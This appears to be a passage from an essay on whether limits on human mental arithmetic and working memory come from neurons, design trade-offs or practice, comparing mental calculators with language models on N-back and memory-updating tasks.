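Those computers needed so many digits, even for data accurate to only three or four, because errors grow during a calculation. If each step adds a small random error, many of the errors cancel, and after N steps the total is about √N times the error of a single step. Errors grow much faster when later steps magnify earlier ones. For example, if a measurement of 100 is wrong by 1 percent and the next step subtracts 98, the result should be 2 but is wrong by 1, an error of 50 percent. Von Neumann pointed out that even a magnification of 5 percent per step multiplies the original error by a billion after 425 steps. The table applies both kinds of growth to a signal accurate to 1 percent.

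| Steps in sequence | Error if each step adds a random 1% | Error if each step magnifies an initial 1% by a twentieth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 1.6% |
| 50 | 7% | 11% |
| 100 | 10% | 132% |
| 200 | 14% | 17,000% |
| 425 | 21% | 1,000,000,000% |

The figure of 5 percent is only an illustration, and real calculations vary. Still, a brain that computed this way could not rely on long chains of steps. Von Neumann inferred that the brain must do much of its work in parallel and very little in sequence. The retina, for example, reorganises the whole visual image in only three successive steps from cell to cell.

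Exact addition is badly suited to a system that is slow and whose errors build up from one step to the next. The obvious method must work through the columns in order because of the carries, and a single wrong digit makes the answer wrong. If the brain is such a system because of its neurons, people should find long sums hard, as they do.

### Why digits avoid the loss

The errors in the table build up because the signals can take any value in a range. They would not build up in a chain of digital units, where each unit sends a 1 if its input is above one half and a 0 otherwise. If noise reduces a 1 to 0.95 on the way to the next unit, that unit still sends a full 1, so no error has accumulated after 425 such steps.

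Digital computers contain parts that restore weakened pulses to a standard strength and shape. Von Neumann observed that a nerve pulse also has nearly the same form whatever triggers it, so he called the nervous system digital at first sight. The nervous system loses precision because nerves encode quantities as the number of pulses per second, but this does not rule out neurons using another code.

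Digital codes, however, are more vulnerable to lost pulses. Losing one pulse in a hundred changes a rate by 1 percent, but losing the leading digit of a binary number removes at least half its value. Von Neumann therefore thought the brain's code traded arithmetical precision for reliability. An exact adder made of neurons would need some other protection against lost pulses.

### An adder made of neurons

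Fifteen years before von Neumann's book, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts showed how to build logical circuits from simplified nerve cells. The cells in their paper, *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), are threshold units like the one described earlier. Each unit either fires or stays silent, and there is a fixed delay for each step from one unit to the next.

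Two such units are enough to add one column of binary digits. Call the two digits a and b and the incoming carry c. The first is the carry unit already mentioned, and the second computes the digit to write down:

- The carry unit fires if a + b + c is at least 2.
- The sum unit fires if a + b + c − 2 × carry is at least 1.

There are eight possible combinations of inputs. Since both units respond only to the number of 1s, four rows cover them all.

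| Inputs a, b, c | a + b + c | Carry | a + b + c − 2 × carry | Sum digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100, 010, 001 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 110, 101, 011 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In every row, twice the carry plus the sum digit equals the number of 1s, so the column is correct. The term "− 2 × carry" means the carry unit makes it harder for the sum unit to fire. In a nervous system, two inhibitory connections could do this if each raised the sum unit's threshold by one. McCulloch and Pitts began with a stricter kind of inhibition, in which a single inhibitory signal stops a unit from firing, but they proved that a network using either kind can replace one using the other, apart from differences in timing.

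A 20-digit decimal number takes up to 67 binary digits, so an adder for two such numbers needs 67 columns and 134 units. If the neurons that supply the two numbers keep firing until the calculation is over, the carry can pass from one column to the next. At 10 milliseconds per column, this takes 0.67 seconds, and the last sum digit takes another hundredth of a second. Most people would need a pencil and more than half a minute. The 10-millisecond figure is cautious because it includes most of the time a neuron needs to recover after firing. McCulloch and Pitts gave the delay between one neuron and the next as a little more than half a millisecond, and at one millisecond per column the sum would take less than a tenth of a second.

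The design also works with decimal numbers, which most people use. Nine neurons can represent a decimal digit by how many of them fire, so four fire for 4. The carry unit for a column fires if at least 10 of its inputs do. Nine more units give the answer digit. The first fires if the total minus 10 × carry is at least 1, the second if it is at least 2, and so on up to 9. For 7 + 8 with no incoming carry, the total is 15, so the carry unit and five of the answer units fire. Adding two 20-digit numbers this way takes 200 units and only 20 carries, or about 0.2 seconds. The units must be able to tell nine simultaneous inputs from ten, which requires less precision than von Neumann attributed to the nervous system.

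### What the design omits

Real neurons are less reliable than the units in this adder because they sometimes miss a signal or fire without one. If each of the 134 units gave a wrong output once in a thousand times, independently of the others, all of them would be right in 87 percent of sums. With one error in a hundred, the figure would drop to 26 percent.

Redundancy solves most of this problem. Engineers can replace each unit with three copies and use the output that at least two of them give. If each copy fails once in a hundred times, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail at once only about three times in 10,000, which brings the proportion of correct sums back to 96 percent. This requires no new kind of part, because the carry unit already takes the majority of three signals. The units that take the majority can fail too, so a real design would need spare copies of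 them. Even with a hundred neurons for each unit, the adder would use fewer than one in a million of the neurons in a human brain.

McCulloch and Pitts acknowledged a deeper limitation, which is that their units have fixed connections and earlier activity does not affect when they fire. In living neurons, activity can temporarily change how easily a cell fires, and learning changes the network permanently. They proved that, for their purposes, an unchanging network could stand in for a changing one, but denied that this explained how real neurons work. The adder is therefore evidence that a suitable arrangement of neurons could do exact sums quickly, but not that any brain contains such an arrangement or could develop one by practising.

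The calculation also leaves out taking in the numbers and giving the answer. A pocket calculator receives its digits from keys, whereas a person has to recognise them as shapes or sounds and then say, write or type the result. This is a fair objection to comparing people with bare circuits. These steps probably account for a good part of the time people take over an easy sum, but they explain less about hard ones. Players of the phone game were much slower and less accurate at 7 × 8 than at 2 × 3, although both problems have two digits to read and the first has only one more digit to type.

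Some animals have neurons that do simple arithmetic. Butterworth (2017) notes in *The implications for education of an innate numerosity-processing mechanism* that some ant species count their steps to estimate their distance from the nest. One proposed mechanism for counting is an accumulator, which adds the same small amount to a store for each item, and there is evidence that a single neuron can work as one.

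Von Neumann's own rule for random errors shows why counting is safer than most calculations, even though it looks like the kind of long sequence he thought a nervous system must avoid. If each of 1,000 steps adds an amount that is typically off by 5 percent, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the total will typically be wrong by 0.05 × √1,000, or about 1.6 steps, which is less than a fifth of 1 percent. This assumes that the store does not leak and that the errors are independent, and a real ant may do considerably worse. The example shows only that imprecise parts can produce a fairly precise total if no step magnifies earlier errors.

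### People who calculate unusually well

No one has built the adder, so the best available test of the substrate explanation is still to look for people with ordinary neurons who calculate quickly and accurately. Research on exceptional calculators has given no evidence that their neurons fire faster or more precisely than other people's, though few researchers seem to have looked.

The best mental calculator is probably Aaryan Shukla, a 16-year-old from Nashik in India who has won the Mental Calculation World Cup twice. According to Guinness World Records, Shukla has added 50 five-digit numbers in 18.71 seconds, or one every 0.4 seconds, and multiplied ten pairs of eight-digit numbers in 2 minutes 35 seconds. Multiplying one such pair by the ordinary written method requires 64 single-digit products. At 15.5 seconds per pair, that method would leave about a quarter of a second for each product,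 including the adding. The phone players took at least ten times as long for a single product, although their times include typing.

*Mental Calculation World Cup 2024* (World Mental Calculation, 2024) reports that Shukla, competing in Germany, completed ten tasks in 78.08 seconds, adding ten 10-digit numbers in each. That is 0.87 seconds per addition, or almost 13 digits read and added per second. The binary adder would take roughly 0.35 seconds to add two numbers of this size. The best human calculator is therefore within a factor of three of a simple circuit made of slow neurons, even though the human time includes reading the digits and entering the answers. Neurons may still limit how fast anyone can add, but most people add far more slowly than that limit would allow.

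Practice clearly has a lot to do with this. Infobae's *La historia de Aaryan Shukla* (2026) quotes Shukla as saying he practises for five or six hours a day. It also says that his parents noticed an unusual ability when he was six, so we cannot tell from his case how much is due to talent and how much to training. Shukla says he cannot explain what happens in his head.

### How one calculator did it

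Rüdiger Gamm, a German mental calculator, is a better case for separating the two. Gamm says he was very bad at arithmetic at school. He took it up at about twenty, after finding a method for working out the day of the week for any date, and then trained for up to four hours a day to prepare for a television contest. He learned to calculate ninth powers and fifth roots, and to divide one prime number by another to 60 decimal places.

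Pesenti, Seron and colleagues (1999), in *Basic and Exceptional Calculation Abilities in a Calculating Prodigy*, explained this kind of skill by three things: efficient long-term memory, knowledge of methods of calculation, and good short-term memory. A problem such as 68 × 76 shows how the first two work together. The direct method has four products and three additions:

1. 60 × 70 = 4200
2. 60 × 6 = 360
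3. 8 × 70 = 560
4. 8 × 6 = 48
5. 4200 + 360 = 4560
6. 4560 + 560 = 5120
7. 5120 + 48 = 5168

Six of these results are only intermediate steps. With some practice at such problems, Gamm solved them in about five seconds each, with few mistakes. He squared two-digit numbers in just over one second, because he had memorised the squares. Knowing squares also shortens other problems. Since 68 is 72 − 4 and 76 is 72 + 4, their product is 72² − 4², or 5184 − 16. Anyone who knows both squares can reach 5168 with one subtraction. It is not known whether Gamm used this short cut, but he had learned many others, along with tables of squares, cubes and roots.

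The same group later used positron emission tomography, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow, to scan Gamm and six non-experts. The researchers compared difficult calculations with the recall of memorised arithmetic facts. Both Gamm and the others used many visual areas when they calculated. Gamm alone also used areas in the right frontal lobe and near the hippocampus that help people store and recall particular events. The researchers concluded that he did more than make the ordinary calculating areas work harder. He could switch between the effortful short-term storage that everyone uses and a much more efficient long-term store, where he could keep intermediate results.

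Gamm is only one person, and nobody scanned him before he began to train, so his brain might have been unusual all along. Still, the comparison fits the view that he had found a different method. A non-expert who multiplies 68 by 76 has to fit six intermediate results into a memory that holds only a few items. Gamm seems to have stored such results elsewhere, much as a computer writes data to disk when its main memory is full.

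### The imagined abacus

People who use a mental abacus avoid the multiplication table's confusions in another way, at least when they add. Each column of a Japanese abacus has one bead worth five and four worth one, so 7 is the five-bead and two of the others. People learn to add by moving real beads according to fixed rules, and after enough practice they only picture the beads. To carry, they picture beads moving in the next column. Of the methods people use, this is the closest to the adding circuit, because the user keeps a few bead positions apart and follows a short list of moves, and doesn't need to remember 7 + 8 as a fact that resembles 7 + 9.

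David Barner, Michael Frank and colleagues tested whether ordinary schoolchildren could learn mental abacus. For three years they followed 204 children in India, aged five to seven at the start, who were randomly assigned to abacus training or the same amount of extra mathematics lessons. The abacus group ended up better at arithmetic, but The Psychologist reports that children who had started with weak spatial and working memory did not make the exceptional gains. The training taught the children a better use for their existing ability to hold and manipulate images, but did not improve that ability.

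Frank and Barner had earlier found signs of the same limit in experts, who seem able to picture only three or four columns at a time, about as many separate objects as most people can keep in visual memory. They must therefore add longer numbers in parts. Experts still have the usual memory limit, but they have learned to store more useful information in each of the few places available.

### Savants and their opposites

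Savants have serious difficulties outside their one exceptional skill. Butterworth describes several whose skill was calculation. Zacharias Dase, a nineteenth-century calculator who helped the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss with numerical tables, was known among mathematicians for "extreme stupidity". One pair of twins who could name the weekday of almost any date had estimated IQs in the 60s. An autistic boy who could neither speak nor understand language recognised large prime numbers, and found the factors of other numbers, faster than an adult with a mathematics degree.

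The older stories rest on the opinions of contemporaries, who may have judged unfairly. The boy's case is harder to dismiss, and it shows that a person can calculate well without reciting number facts in words. None of these cases shows that the brain as a whole is ordinary. In one autistic calendar calculator, part of the parietal lobe was thicker than in a comparison group, and several other regions were thinner. But these are differences in the amount and location of tissue, while the substrate explanation is about what a neuron can do.

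Highly educated people can have the opposite pattern. Butterworth quotes a cosmologist who works out 4 + 3 by counting. A student of English at a leading American university, asked for 9 × 4, hesitated between 52 and 45 and settled on 47. When the experimenter suggested 36, the student didn't think it was a better guess. Butterworth attributes such difficulties to a weakness in an inherited mechanism for handling numbers of objects. Other researchers dispute how much of arithmetic depends on such a mechanism. Either way, a general defect in neurons would be a poor explanation, since these people have no trouble with cosmology or literature.

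### What practice leaves unchanged

Practice has greatly increased the speed of calculation, but its effect on memory is narrower. When Pesenti and colleagues tested how many digits Gamm could repeat after hearing them once, he managed 11 in the original order and 12 in reverse, while the comparison group averaged 7.2 and 5.8. His memory for letters, however, was in the normal range. If training or talent had enlarged his working memory in general, he should have remembered more letters too. More likely, he had learned so much about numbers that he could organise a string of digits into familiar pieces.

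The number sense also seems to stay the same. In *Does a Calculation Prodigy Differ from Other Individuals*, Sautter, Hohol and colleagues tested Gert Mittring, who co-wrote the paper and holds records for mental calculation. He can find the thirteenth root of a 100-digit number. He judged whether single digits were odd or even, and large or small. Like the comparison groups, which included engineers and mathematicians, he was affected by how large the digits were and how close together in value. Ordinary people varied enough that the study could have missed a small advantage. Even so, decades of exact calculation had not replaced his approximate sense of quantity with an exact one.

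The best human calculators also make mistakes. The World Cup deducts a point for each wrong answer. In the seven-minute addition round, Shukla solved 34 problems correctly but his published score was 29, so he got 5 of 39 wrong. Each problem contained 100 digits. If every wrong answer came from a single slip, he made one for about every 780 digits. That is impressive for a person, but an electronic calculator with that error rate would be useless. Some of these errors must come from choosing speed over accuracy, since Hiko Chiba of Japan answered 20 problems in the same round without an error.

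A surprise task at the same event exposed a different weakness. Competitors had ten minutes to solve problems such as (13579 × 86420) − (31415 × 27182). Shukla needs about five seconds to multiply two five-digit numbers, so someone with his speed should finish dozens. Yet no one got more than two right, a score reached by Boris Quach and Andy Robertshaw. Competitors could either hold one product of up to ten digits in mind while working out the other, or combine both multiplications digit by digit and keep track of the signs. Neither fits a well-practised routine. The difficulty was that the new problem required them to hold more in memory than their old methods did. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain it, since Shukla answered all 30 questions correctly in another surprise round, which strung together products of two-digit numbers.

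### What neurons can compute and what a person can make them compute

The speed and precision of neurons determine what some arrangement of them could calculate, but what a person can learn to calculate also depends on which of those arrangements instruction and practice can produce. An ant can count its steps, but it isn't clear that it can count anything else, so it may not be able to use the neurons that do the counting for any other purpose. Similarly, the human retina performs a great deal of computation on every image, but people can't use it to do arithmetic.

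Von Neumann came close to this distinction. A computer can imitate another machine by running a program that translates the other machine's instructions into its own, and each imitated instruction may take many steps. He suggested that mathematics might be a secondary language of this kind, running on top of the quite different one that the nervous system uses. He did not use this idea to explain slow mental arithmetic, but it fits. The adder needs one neural step for each carry, while a person has to recognise symbols, recall a fact, direct attention to the next column and remember what to do there. Gamm spent about 0.7 seconds on each of the seven steps of 68 × 76, which is enough time for 70 neural steps in sequence at 10 milliseconds each. A phone player's 4.4 seconds for 7 × 8 is enough for 440.

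A defender of the substrate explanation can still reasonably argue that the way neurons learn is the obstacle. The connections between neurons change in response to the activity that passes through them, and people cannot set any particular connection at will. If this is why nobody ends up with a tidy adder of 134 units, then a property of the cells does limit human arithmetic. But this differs from the original explanation, which was that neurons' signals are slow and imprecise, a problem that electronic parts would fix. Engineers could reproduce the neurons' way of learning in silicon, and artificial networks with fast and accurate parts can also fail to learn methods that they have the capacity to carry out.

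It is also unclear how close practice can bring people to the limits of their neurons. Before the 2024 World Cup, the record for dividing ten 10-digit numbers by five-digit numbers was 41.62 seconds. Kaloyan Geshev, then 14, cut it to 32.38 seconds over the weekend of the contest. In April 2026, according to Infobae, Shukla did ten divisions of that size in 28.81 seconds.

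## Whether some limits would appear in any well-designed mind

The kind of memory that makes people confuse 7 × 8 with 6 × 8 also usefully reminds them of lions when they meet a tiger. If no mind could have that benefit without the confusion, a careful engineer would have designed much the same memory as natural selection produced. This trade-off explanation predicts that an artificial mind will share the limit, but only if removing it would have about the same drawbacks for a machine as for a person, and the trade-offs in brains and computers differ a good deal.

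### What people are short of

*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) traces much of human thinking to three limits. People have limited time, because everything they learn has to fit into well under a million hours of experience. They have limited computation, because each person has one brain and cannot add to it. They have limited communication, because nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another.

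Many familiar features of intelligence look like ways of coping with these shortages. Dividing a problem into subgoals, for instance, saves computation. Computers have found the shortest solution to a Rubik's cube from every position, and it never takes more than 20 moves. But these solutions have little structure, so using them would require a huge lookup table. The fastest human solvers take about 50 moves, using methods that fit in a short booklet and go through stages such as completing one side. Griffiths likewise regards teaching and language as partial substitutes for copying information directly from one brain to another.

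AI systems escape much of this, as the table shows.

| Limitation | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Less than a million hours of experience | GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from over 400 billion tokens, or some 5,000 years of non-stop speech |
| Computation | One brain of fixed size | Engineers can add processors for as long as someone pays for them |
| Communication | Speech, writing and example | Engineers can copy what one system has learned into another |

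In some jobs, artificial minds can face the same shortages of data, time and computation that people do. An assistant adapting to a new user starts with only a few examples, and a program that drives a car cannot take an hour over a decision. Computation also costs money, so a company may prefer a cheaper, approximate method, much as a tired student takes a shortcut to save effort. However, engineers can change how much computation a machine has available, which they cannot do for a human brain.

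### How much thinking is worth doing

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turn the idea of a budget into a formula. They assume that a mind makes the best use of its limited resources and then work out which method of thinking it would choose. If H is the set of methods that a particular brain can carry out, the resource-rational method h* is:

h* = the method h in H with the highest E[u(result)] − E[cost]

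Here u(result) is the value of the outcome, the cost is the value of the time and mental resources that the method uses, and E is the average over everything that might happen.

Suppose someone needs to know 47 × 38. They can round it to 50 × 40 = 2000 in two seconds, or work out 1786 in thirty. Say the exact answer is worth 10 points and a mistake in the long calculation earns nothing. If the person gets the long calculation right 70 percent of the time, it is worth 7 points on average. The rough answer is worth 6 points to someone ordering chairs for a hall but only 1 to someone filling in a tax return. Each second spent on either method takes away a tenth of a point.

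| Who needs the answer | Rough method | Exact method | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person ordering chairs | 6 − 0.2 = 5.8 | 7 − 3 = 4 | Rough |
| Person filling in a tax return | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 7 − 3 = 4 | Exact |
| Computer ordering chairs | 6 − 0 = 6 | 10 − 0 = 10 | Exact |

These numbers are invented, but the result for the computer hardly depends on them. When calculation takes almost no time and is never wrong, the exact method is better whenever an exact answer is worth more than a rounded one. A habit of rounding that makes sense for a person would be pointless in a machine with an adding circuit. The same formula can therefore explain why people have a limit and predict that a machine will not have it.

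Lieder and Griffiths propose that people don't have to do this calculation in their heads because evolution, development and learning have mostly solved it in advance, leaving them with simple rules that work well on average. They use the assumption that people are resource-rational to generate hypotheses for experiments, without claiming that people are perfectly so, and they accept that even a long run of successes would not prove it. This is a reasonable way to do research, but it makes the assumption hard to refute, because a researcher whose prediction fails can revise which demands on time and mental effort the model includes and try again.

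### Memory as a makeshift

Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus object to the whole approach in a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's article. They argue that if every feature of the brain counts as a constraint, calling the brain optimal within its constraints is uninformative. They consider memory a clear case of bad design. Parachutists have forgotten to pull their ripcords, and pilots use checklists because memory is too unreliable when lives depend on it. People recognise hundreds of schoolmates decades later but forget where they parked three hours ago. Memory tricks, such as picturing items along a familiar route, let ordinary people remember far more than usual, so the everyday limits are not an inevitable result of having neurons.

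Marcus had made this case at length in *Kluge* (2008), whose title is an engineer's word for a clumsy solution that works. In his account, human memory is associative because animals relied on cues long before anyone needed to remember an exact telephone number, and natural selection could only build on what was there. A designer can combine association with exact storage, as in search engines, which store each page at its own address and also let users find it by cues.

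A search for tigers can bring up lions without changing the stored page about tigers, which suggests that association need not cause confusion. This takes extra machinery, but computers have plenty of storage.

In their reply, Lieder and Griffiths agree that neural capacity alone does not explain the failures in the commentary. They suggest that human memory may suit problems that mattered in evolution, such as finding one's way and dealing with other people, and be worse at storing 10-digit numbers as a result. They also point out that a method can be the best on average and still fail in particular cases. Both points are fair, but the reply makes the trade-off much less general. If human memory is a good compromise only for our ancestors' lives, there is no reason to expect the same compromise in an artificial mind unless somebody trains it for a similar life.

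### Why people do one thing at a time

Most people can walk and talk at the same time, but hardly anyone can do two sums at once. General theories of the mind usually assume this kind of limit without explaining it. In *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control*, Musslick and Cohen (2021) attribute it to different tasks sharing representations, the patterns of activity that stand for things such as a colour or a word.

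A mind might respond to an object's colour, shape or position by speaking, pointing or pressing a key, which makes nine possible tasks. If each task had its own pathway, the mind would have to learn all nine from scratch, but it could perform several at once. It could instead have one set of units for each kind of input and each kind of response, and reuse them across tasks. Six sets would then serve all nine tasks, and with ten kinds of input and ten kinds of response, 20 sets would serve 100 tasks. Learning would also be faster, because a mind that can already name colours has half of what it needs to press a different key for each colour.

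The drawback appears when this mind attempts two tasks at once. It cannot name the colour and the shape together, because it has only one voice. More surprisingly, it also has trouble naming the colour while pointing according to the shape, although the two tasks use different inputs and different responses. The mind has previously learned to point according to colour, so its colour units are connected to its pointing units. When both sets of units are active, the colour influences where it points.

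Musslick, Öczimder and colleagues (2018), in *On the Rational Boundedness of Cognitive Control*, suggest that the limit on multitasking comes from a trade-off with efficient learning. In simulations of simple networks, even modest sharing of representations between tasks sharply reduced the number of tasks a network could do at once, and making the network larger hardly helped. The Association for Psychological Science's *Cognitive Crossroads* reports Cohen's comparison with firemen, who are often seen at fires but do not cause them. On this view, concentrating on one task is a way of managing the problem rather than its cause.

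This is a better candidate for a general trade-off than rough arithmetic is, because the argument does not depend on neurons. Any network that reuses its parts should face some version of it. But the argument applies only within a single network. Engineers who want two tasks done at once can run two copies of the network, each with all the benefits of shared learning, and give one task to each. People cannot do this, because of the limit on communication that Griffiths describes.

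### Ten bits per second

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2025), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about ten bits of information per second, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A fast typist, for example, produces about 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. Zheng and Meister get similar figures for other skilled activities, including memory contests and video games, although the senses take in something like a billion bits per second. They suggest that brains began as systems for steering an animal through its surroundings. An animal can follow only one path at a time, and ten bits per second was enough in the world our ancestors lived in.

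Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in *The Brain Works at More Than 10 Bits per Second* (2025) that the estimate leaves out much of what the nervous system does to control the body, such as the constant small corrections that keep a person upright. The disagreement is partly about what to count, because Zheng and Meister count deliberate choices. Someone walking across a room makes few of those, while their muscles receive many commands.

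The same ambiguity affects arithmetic. A random decimal digit carries 3.3 bits. When Aaryan Shukla added almost 13 digits per second, he took in more than 40 bits per second, all of which could affect the answer. Yet his answers came to only about 11 digits every 7.8 seconds, or fewer than five bits per second.

Neither figure looks like a limit on minds in general. A language model that writes 100 tokens a second, of about four characters each, produces some 400 bits per second by the measure by which a typist produces ten. If people are slow because their ancestors lived in a slow world, that explanation is also evolutionary and gives no reason to expect a machine to be slow.

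### Why working memory might have to be small

Researchers can test the trade-off explanation more directly on working memory, because they have given similar tasks to people and to language models. People can hold about four items in mind. They can usually repeat about seven digits, but only because they combine some of the digits into larger pieces.

Frankland, Webb and Cohen argue in *No Coincidence, George* that this small capacity is a trade-off for understanding new situations quickly. The title refers to the psychologist George Miller, who noticed in 1956 that people have similar limits in three different tasks: remembering items for a short time, seeing how many objects there are without counting, and ranking sounds by pitch. Miller decided that the similarity was a coincidence.

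A mind with a separate unit for every combination of ten colours, ten shapes and ten places would need 1,000 units. A mind that shares units across combinations, with one for each colour, shape and place, needs only thirty, and it can represent combinations it has never met. But a yellow square and a red circle seen together activate the same colour and shape units as a yellow circle and a red square. To tell the two scenes apart, the mind needs temporary links, such as one between yellow and square. Each further object adds more links among the same few units, and the links begin to interfere with one another.

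Frankland and colleagues model these links with a Hopfield network, which stores a pattern by strengthening the connections between units that are active together. When it holds few patterns, the network can restore a whole pattern from part of it. Beyond a critical number of patterns, retrieval suddenly fails, and the network tends to produce blends of the stored patterns. In large networks, the critical number is about 14 percent of the number of units.

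An efficient code uses few units, since 20 units that are either on or off can distinguish more than a million states. Fourteen percent of 20 is about three, so a code that can represent a million things might hold only three of them at once, though the 14 percent rule is not exact for such a small network. Frankland and colleagues report that their model reproduces human error rates and response times in memory tasks, as well as the other two limits Miller noticed.

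The argument implies that some interference is likely in any mind that reuses its parts, but not that the limit must be three or four items. That number depends on how the network stores its links, and researchers have since worked on variants of the Hopfield network that hold far more. A designer can increase working memory by adding units or using a better storage rule.

### Language models on the N-back task

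Language models struggle with the N-back task, a standard test of working memory, even though a transformer's attention can reach any earlier position in its input. In this task, people see a series of letters and decide whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. If the task is 2-back and the letters are r, t, k, r, the correct answer for the last r is "no match", because the letter two places back is t. The first r is called a lure, because it is the right letter in the wrong place. People get worse as N increases, and lures cause most of the cases in which they wrongly report a match.

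*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) found the same pattern in 15 language models with 70 million to 14 billion weights. The median score for telling matches from non-matches, where 0 means guessing, fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.91 at N = 4 and 0.52 at N = 6. For an unbiased model shown equal numbers of each, this would be a drop from about 90 to about 60 percent correct. At N = 2, the typical model wrongly accepted 79 percent of lures next to the target but only 4 percent of other non-matches.

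Blurred attention could explain this, if a model that should attend to the letter two places back also attended to the letters on either side. Alternatively, attention might find the right letter while information from the other letters interfered with the decision. Gong tested these explanations by examining the attention heads (the separate attention operations within each layer) that contributed most to the task. When models missed a match, these heads had attended to the wrong position in only 16 percent of cases at N = 2, 7 percent at N = 3, and 8 percent at N = 4.

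When models accepted a lure, the heads had usually attended to it, as expected of heads that search for a matching letter. But the models' internal activity still contained the information needed to reject it. Gong trained a simple classifier on that activity, and at N = 2 it told matches from lures almost perfectly. It correctly identified 95 percent of the lures that a typical model had accepted.

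Gong then changed the models' internal workings. Sharpening the attention of the most important heads raised the median score by 0.05. Removing half of the information about which letters had appeared, except at the target, raised it by 0.60 and helped in 42 of 43 comparisons. This change raised the largest model's score at N = 3 from 1.60 to 3.38, which was better than its unaided score at N = 2. Removing the same amount of randomly chosen information had almost no effect. The method is not a practical remedy, because the researcher must already know which letter is the target, but it shows that interference causes a large part of the difficulty, as it does in human memory for the multiplication table.

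Gong's smallest networks are the best evidence on whether the limit is a necessary trade-off. Transformers with one attention layer, trained only on N-back, got worse as N increased, but those with two layers and a suitable way of marking position did not. One of these two-layer networks, trained on all values of N together, scored above 7 on each. The language models had between 6 and 48 layers, more than enough for a good method. This suggests that they have the limit because training on text doesn't produce such a method.

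A defender of the trade-off can fairly object that a tiny network with only one task has no other abilities to lose. Gong's experiments measured only N-back, so answering this objection would require training a general language model on N-back until the limit disappeared, then checking whether its other abilities had suffered.

### Old values and new ones

*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) studied interference in a task closer to everyday work. A patient's blood pressure might be 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge. Someone who needs the latest reading has to ignore the other two. Psychologists use the term proactive interference when earlier information disturbs memory for newer information.

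Wang and Sun gave language models lists with up to 46 categories and between 3 and 400 successive values for each, all mixed together. They asked for the latest value in every category. Each doubling of the number of values per category lowered accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points. The wrong answers were mostly older values, although at high loads the models increasingly gave values that had never appeared.

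The number of categories a model had to report mattered more than the length of the list. When Wang and Sun kept the length fixed and changed only the number of categories, one model's accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent with two categories to less than 5 percent with 46. Larger models did better, but the maximum length of input a model could accept made no significant difference.

Telling the models to forget earlier values hardly helped, and their mistakes clustered around values that came just before the instruction. It worked much better when Wang and Sun inserted a fake exchange in which the assistant seemed to have already answered the question about the earlier values. Chain of thought did not generally improve performance, and models could correctly state that the answer was at the end of the list and still give an old value.

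People's errors, by contrast, level off as outdated information accumulates, and people can deliberately set it aside. Wang and Sun base this on earlier psychological experiments. It seems unlikely that anyone could follow 46 categories through 400 updates. Their tests of language models ended in May 2025, so the scores may not apply to current models.

### How the same models can look superhuman

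Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, seem to have found the opposite. They gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine language models. The people could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while every model managed 20. Most models also scored close to full marks on questions about a passage, while people got about 7 out of 10.

The N-back results were less uniform. People were right 86.6 percent of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 97.6 percent and GPT-5.4 93.1 percent, but three of the nine models did worse than people. One of the three scored zero, probably because it failed to give its answers in the required form. Forgetting cannot explain a zero, because even random guesses would sometimes be right, and the same model reached 85 percent when it worked from notes.

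The two sets of results are compatible because the tasks require different things. To repeat a list of digits, a model copies every item in order from text that is still in its input. In N-back and the updating task, it has to use one item and keep many similar ones from affecting the answer. People find long lists of digits hard because they forget some of the digits. A transformer still has every item in its input, but similar items can interfere when it has to use just one.

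The tests also differed in difficulty. Wang and colleagues tested only up to 3-back and reported plain accuracy, which, if matches are rare, can be high even for a model that nearly always answers "different". Most of their models were newer than Gong's, and some could write out a chain of thought. Even in Wang and Sun's experiment, the medium and large models scored perfectly at first, when there were few updates.

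It is therefore misleading to ask how many items a language model can hold, as one might ask about a person. Wang and colleagues tried to impose a human-like limit by letting models keep only four short notes and answer from those. Several models then recalled between seven and nine digits, close to the human average. Claude Opus 4.6 still recalled 20, an average of five per note. It could get round the limit on the number of notes by putting more into each one, as experts do with the places on an imagined abacus.

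The models' mistakes also differed from people's. When Wang and colleagues told the models to behave like people with limited memory, 87 percent of the models' wrong answers in the digit task had the right number of digits, compared with 55 percent of people's. The models tended to repeat the whole list with one or two digits changed in the middle, which people rarely do.

### What the likeness proves

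People and language models both fall for lures, but the models have no nerve cells. Slow or imprecise nerve cells therefore cannot be the common cause, although they might add to the problem in people. Gong considers the results consistent with the view that interference between items limits human working memory. This seems right, but two systems can suffer from interference for different reasons.

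The models, however, learned from human writing and may have picked up human habits from it. They may also have learned a way of searching that suits ordinary text. A reader rarely needs to know which word came exactly three places earlier, but often needs to find the last mention of a person or object. A network trained to predict text would therefore benefit from looking for matching content, which leads it to the lure on the N-back task. If the errors were learned in this way, training on text in which exact positions mattered should reduce them.

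Gong's small networks show that human text is not necessary for the effect. They were given only artificial sequences of letters, yet those with a single attention layer still got worse as N increased. So did a state-space model, which carries a running summary forward instead of using attention. The two-layer transformers did not get worse. Networks seem to run into interference easily, but at least in a small network built for one task, a better method removes it.

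### Weber's law in vision networks

Networks that recognise images also allow a comparison that leaves out human text. People and monkeys judge quantities by their ratio, as Weber's law describes. Khaled Nasr, Pooja Viswanathan and Andreas Nieder (2019), in *Number Detectors Spontaneously Emerge in a Deep Neural Network Designed for Visual Object Recognition*, looked for the same pattern in a network they had trained to classify photographs but had taught nothing about numbers. When they showed it arrays of dots, almost a tenth of the units in one of its last layers each responded most strongly to a particular number. The units for larger numbers responded to a wider range, much like number-sensitive neurons in monkeys.

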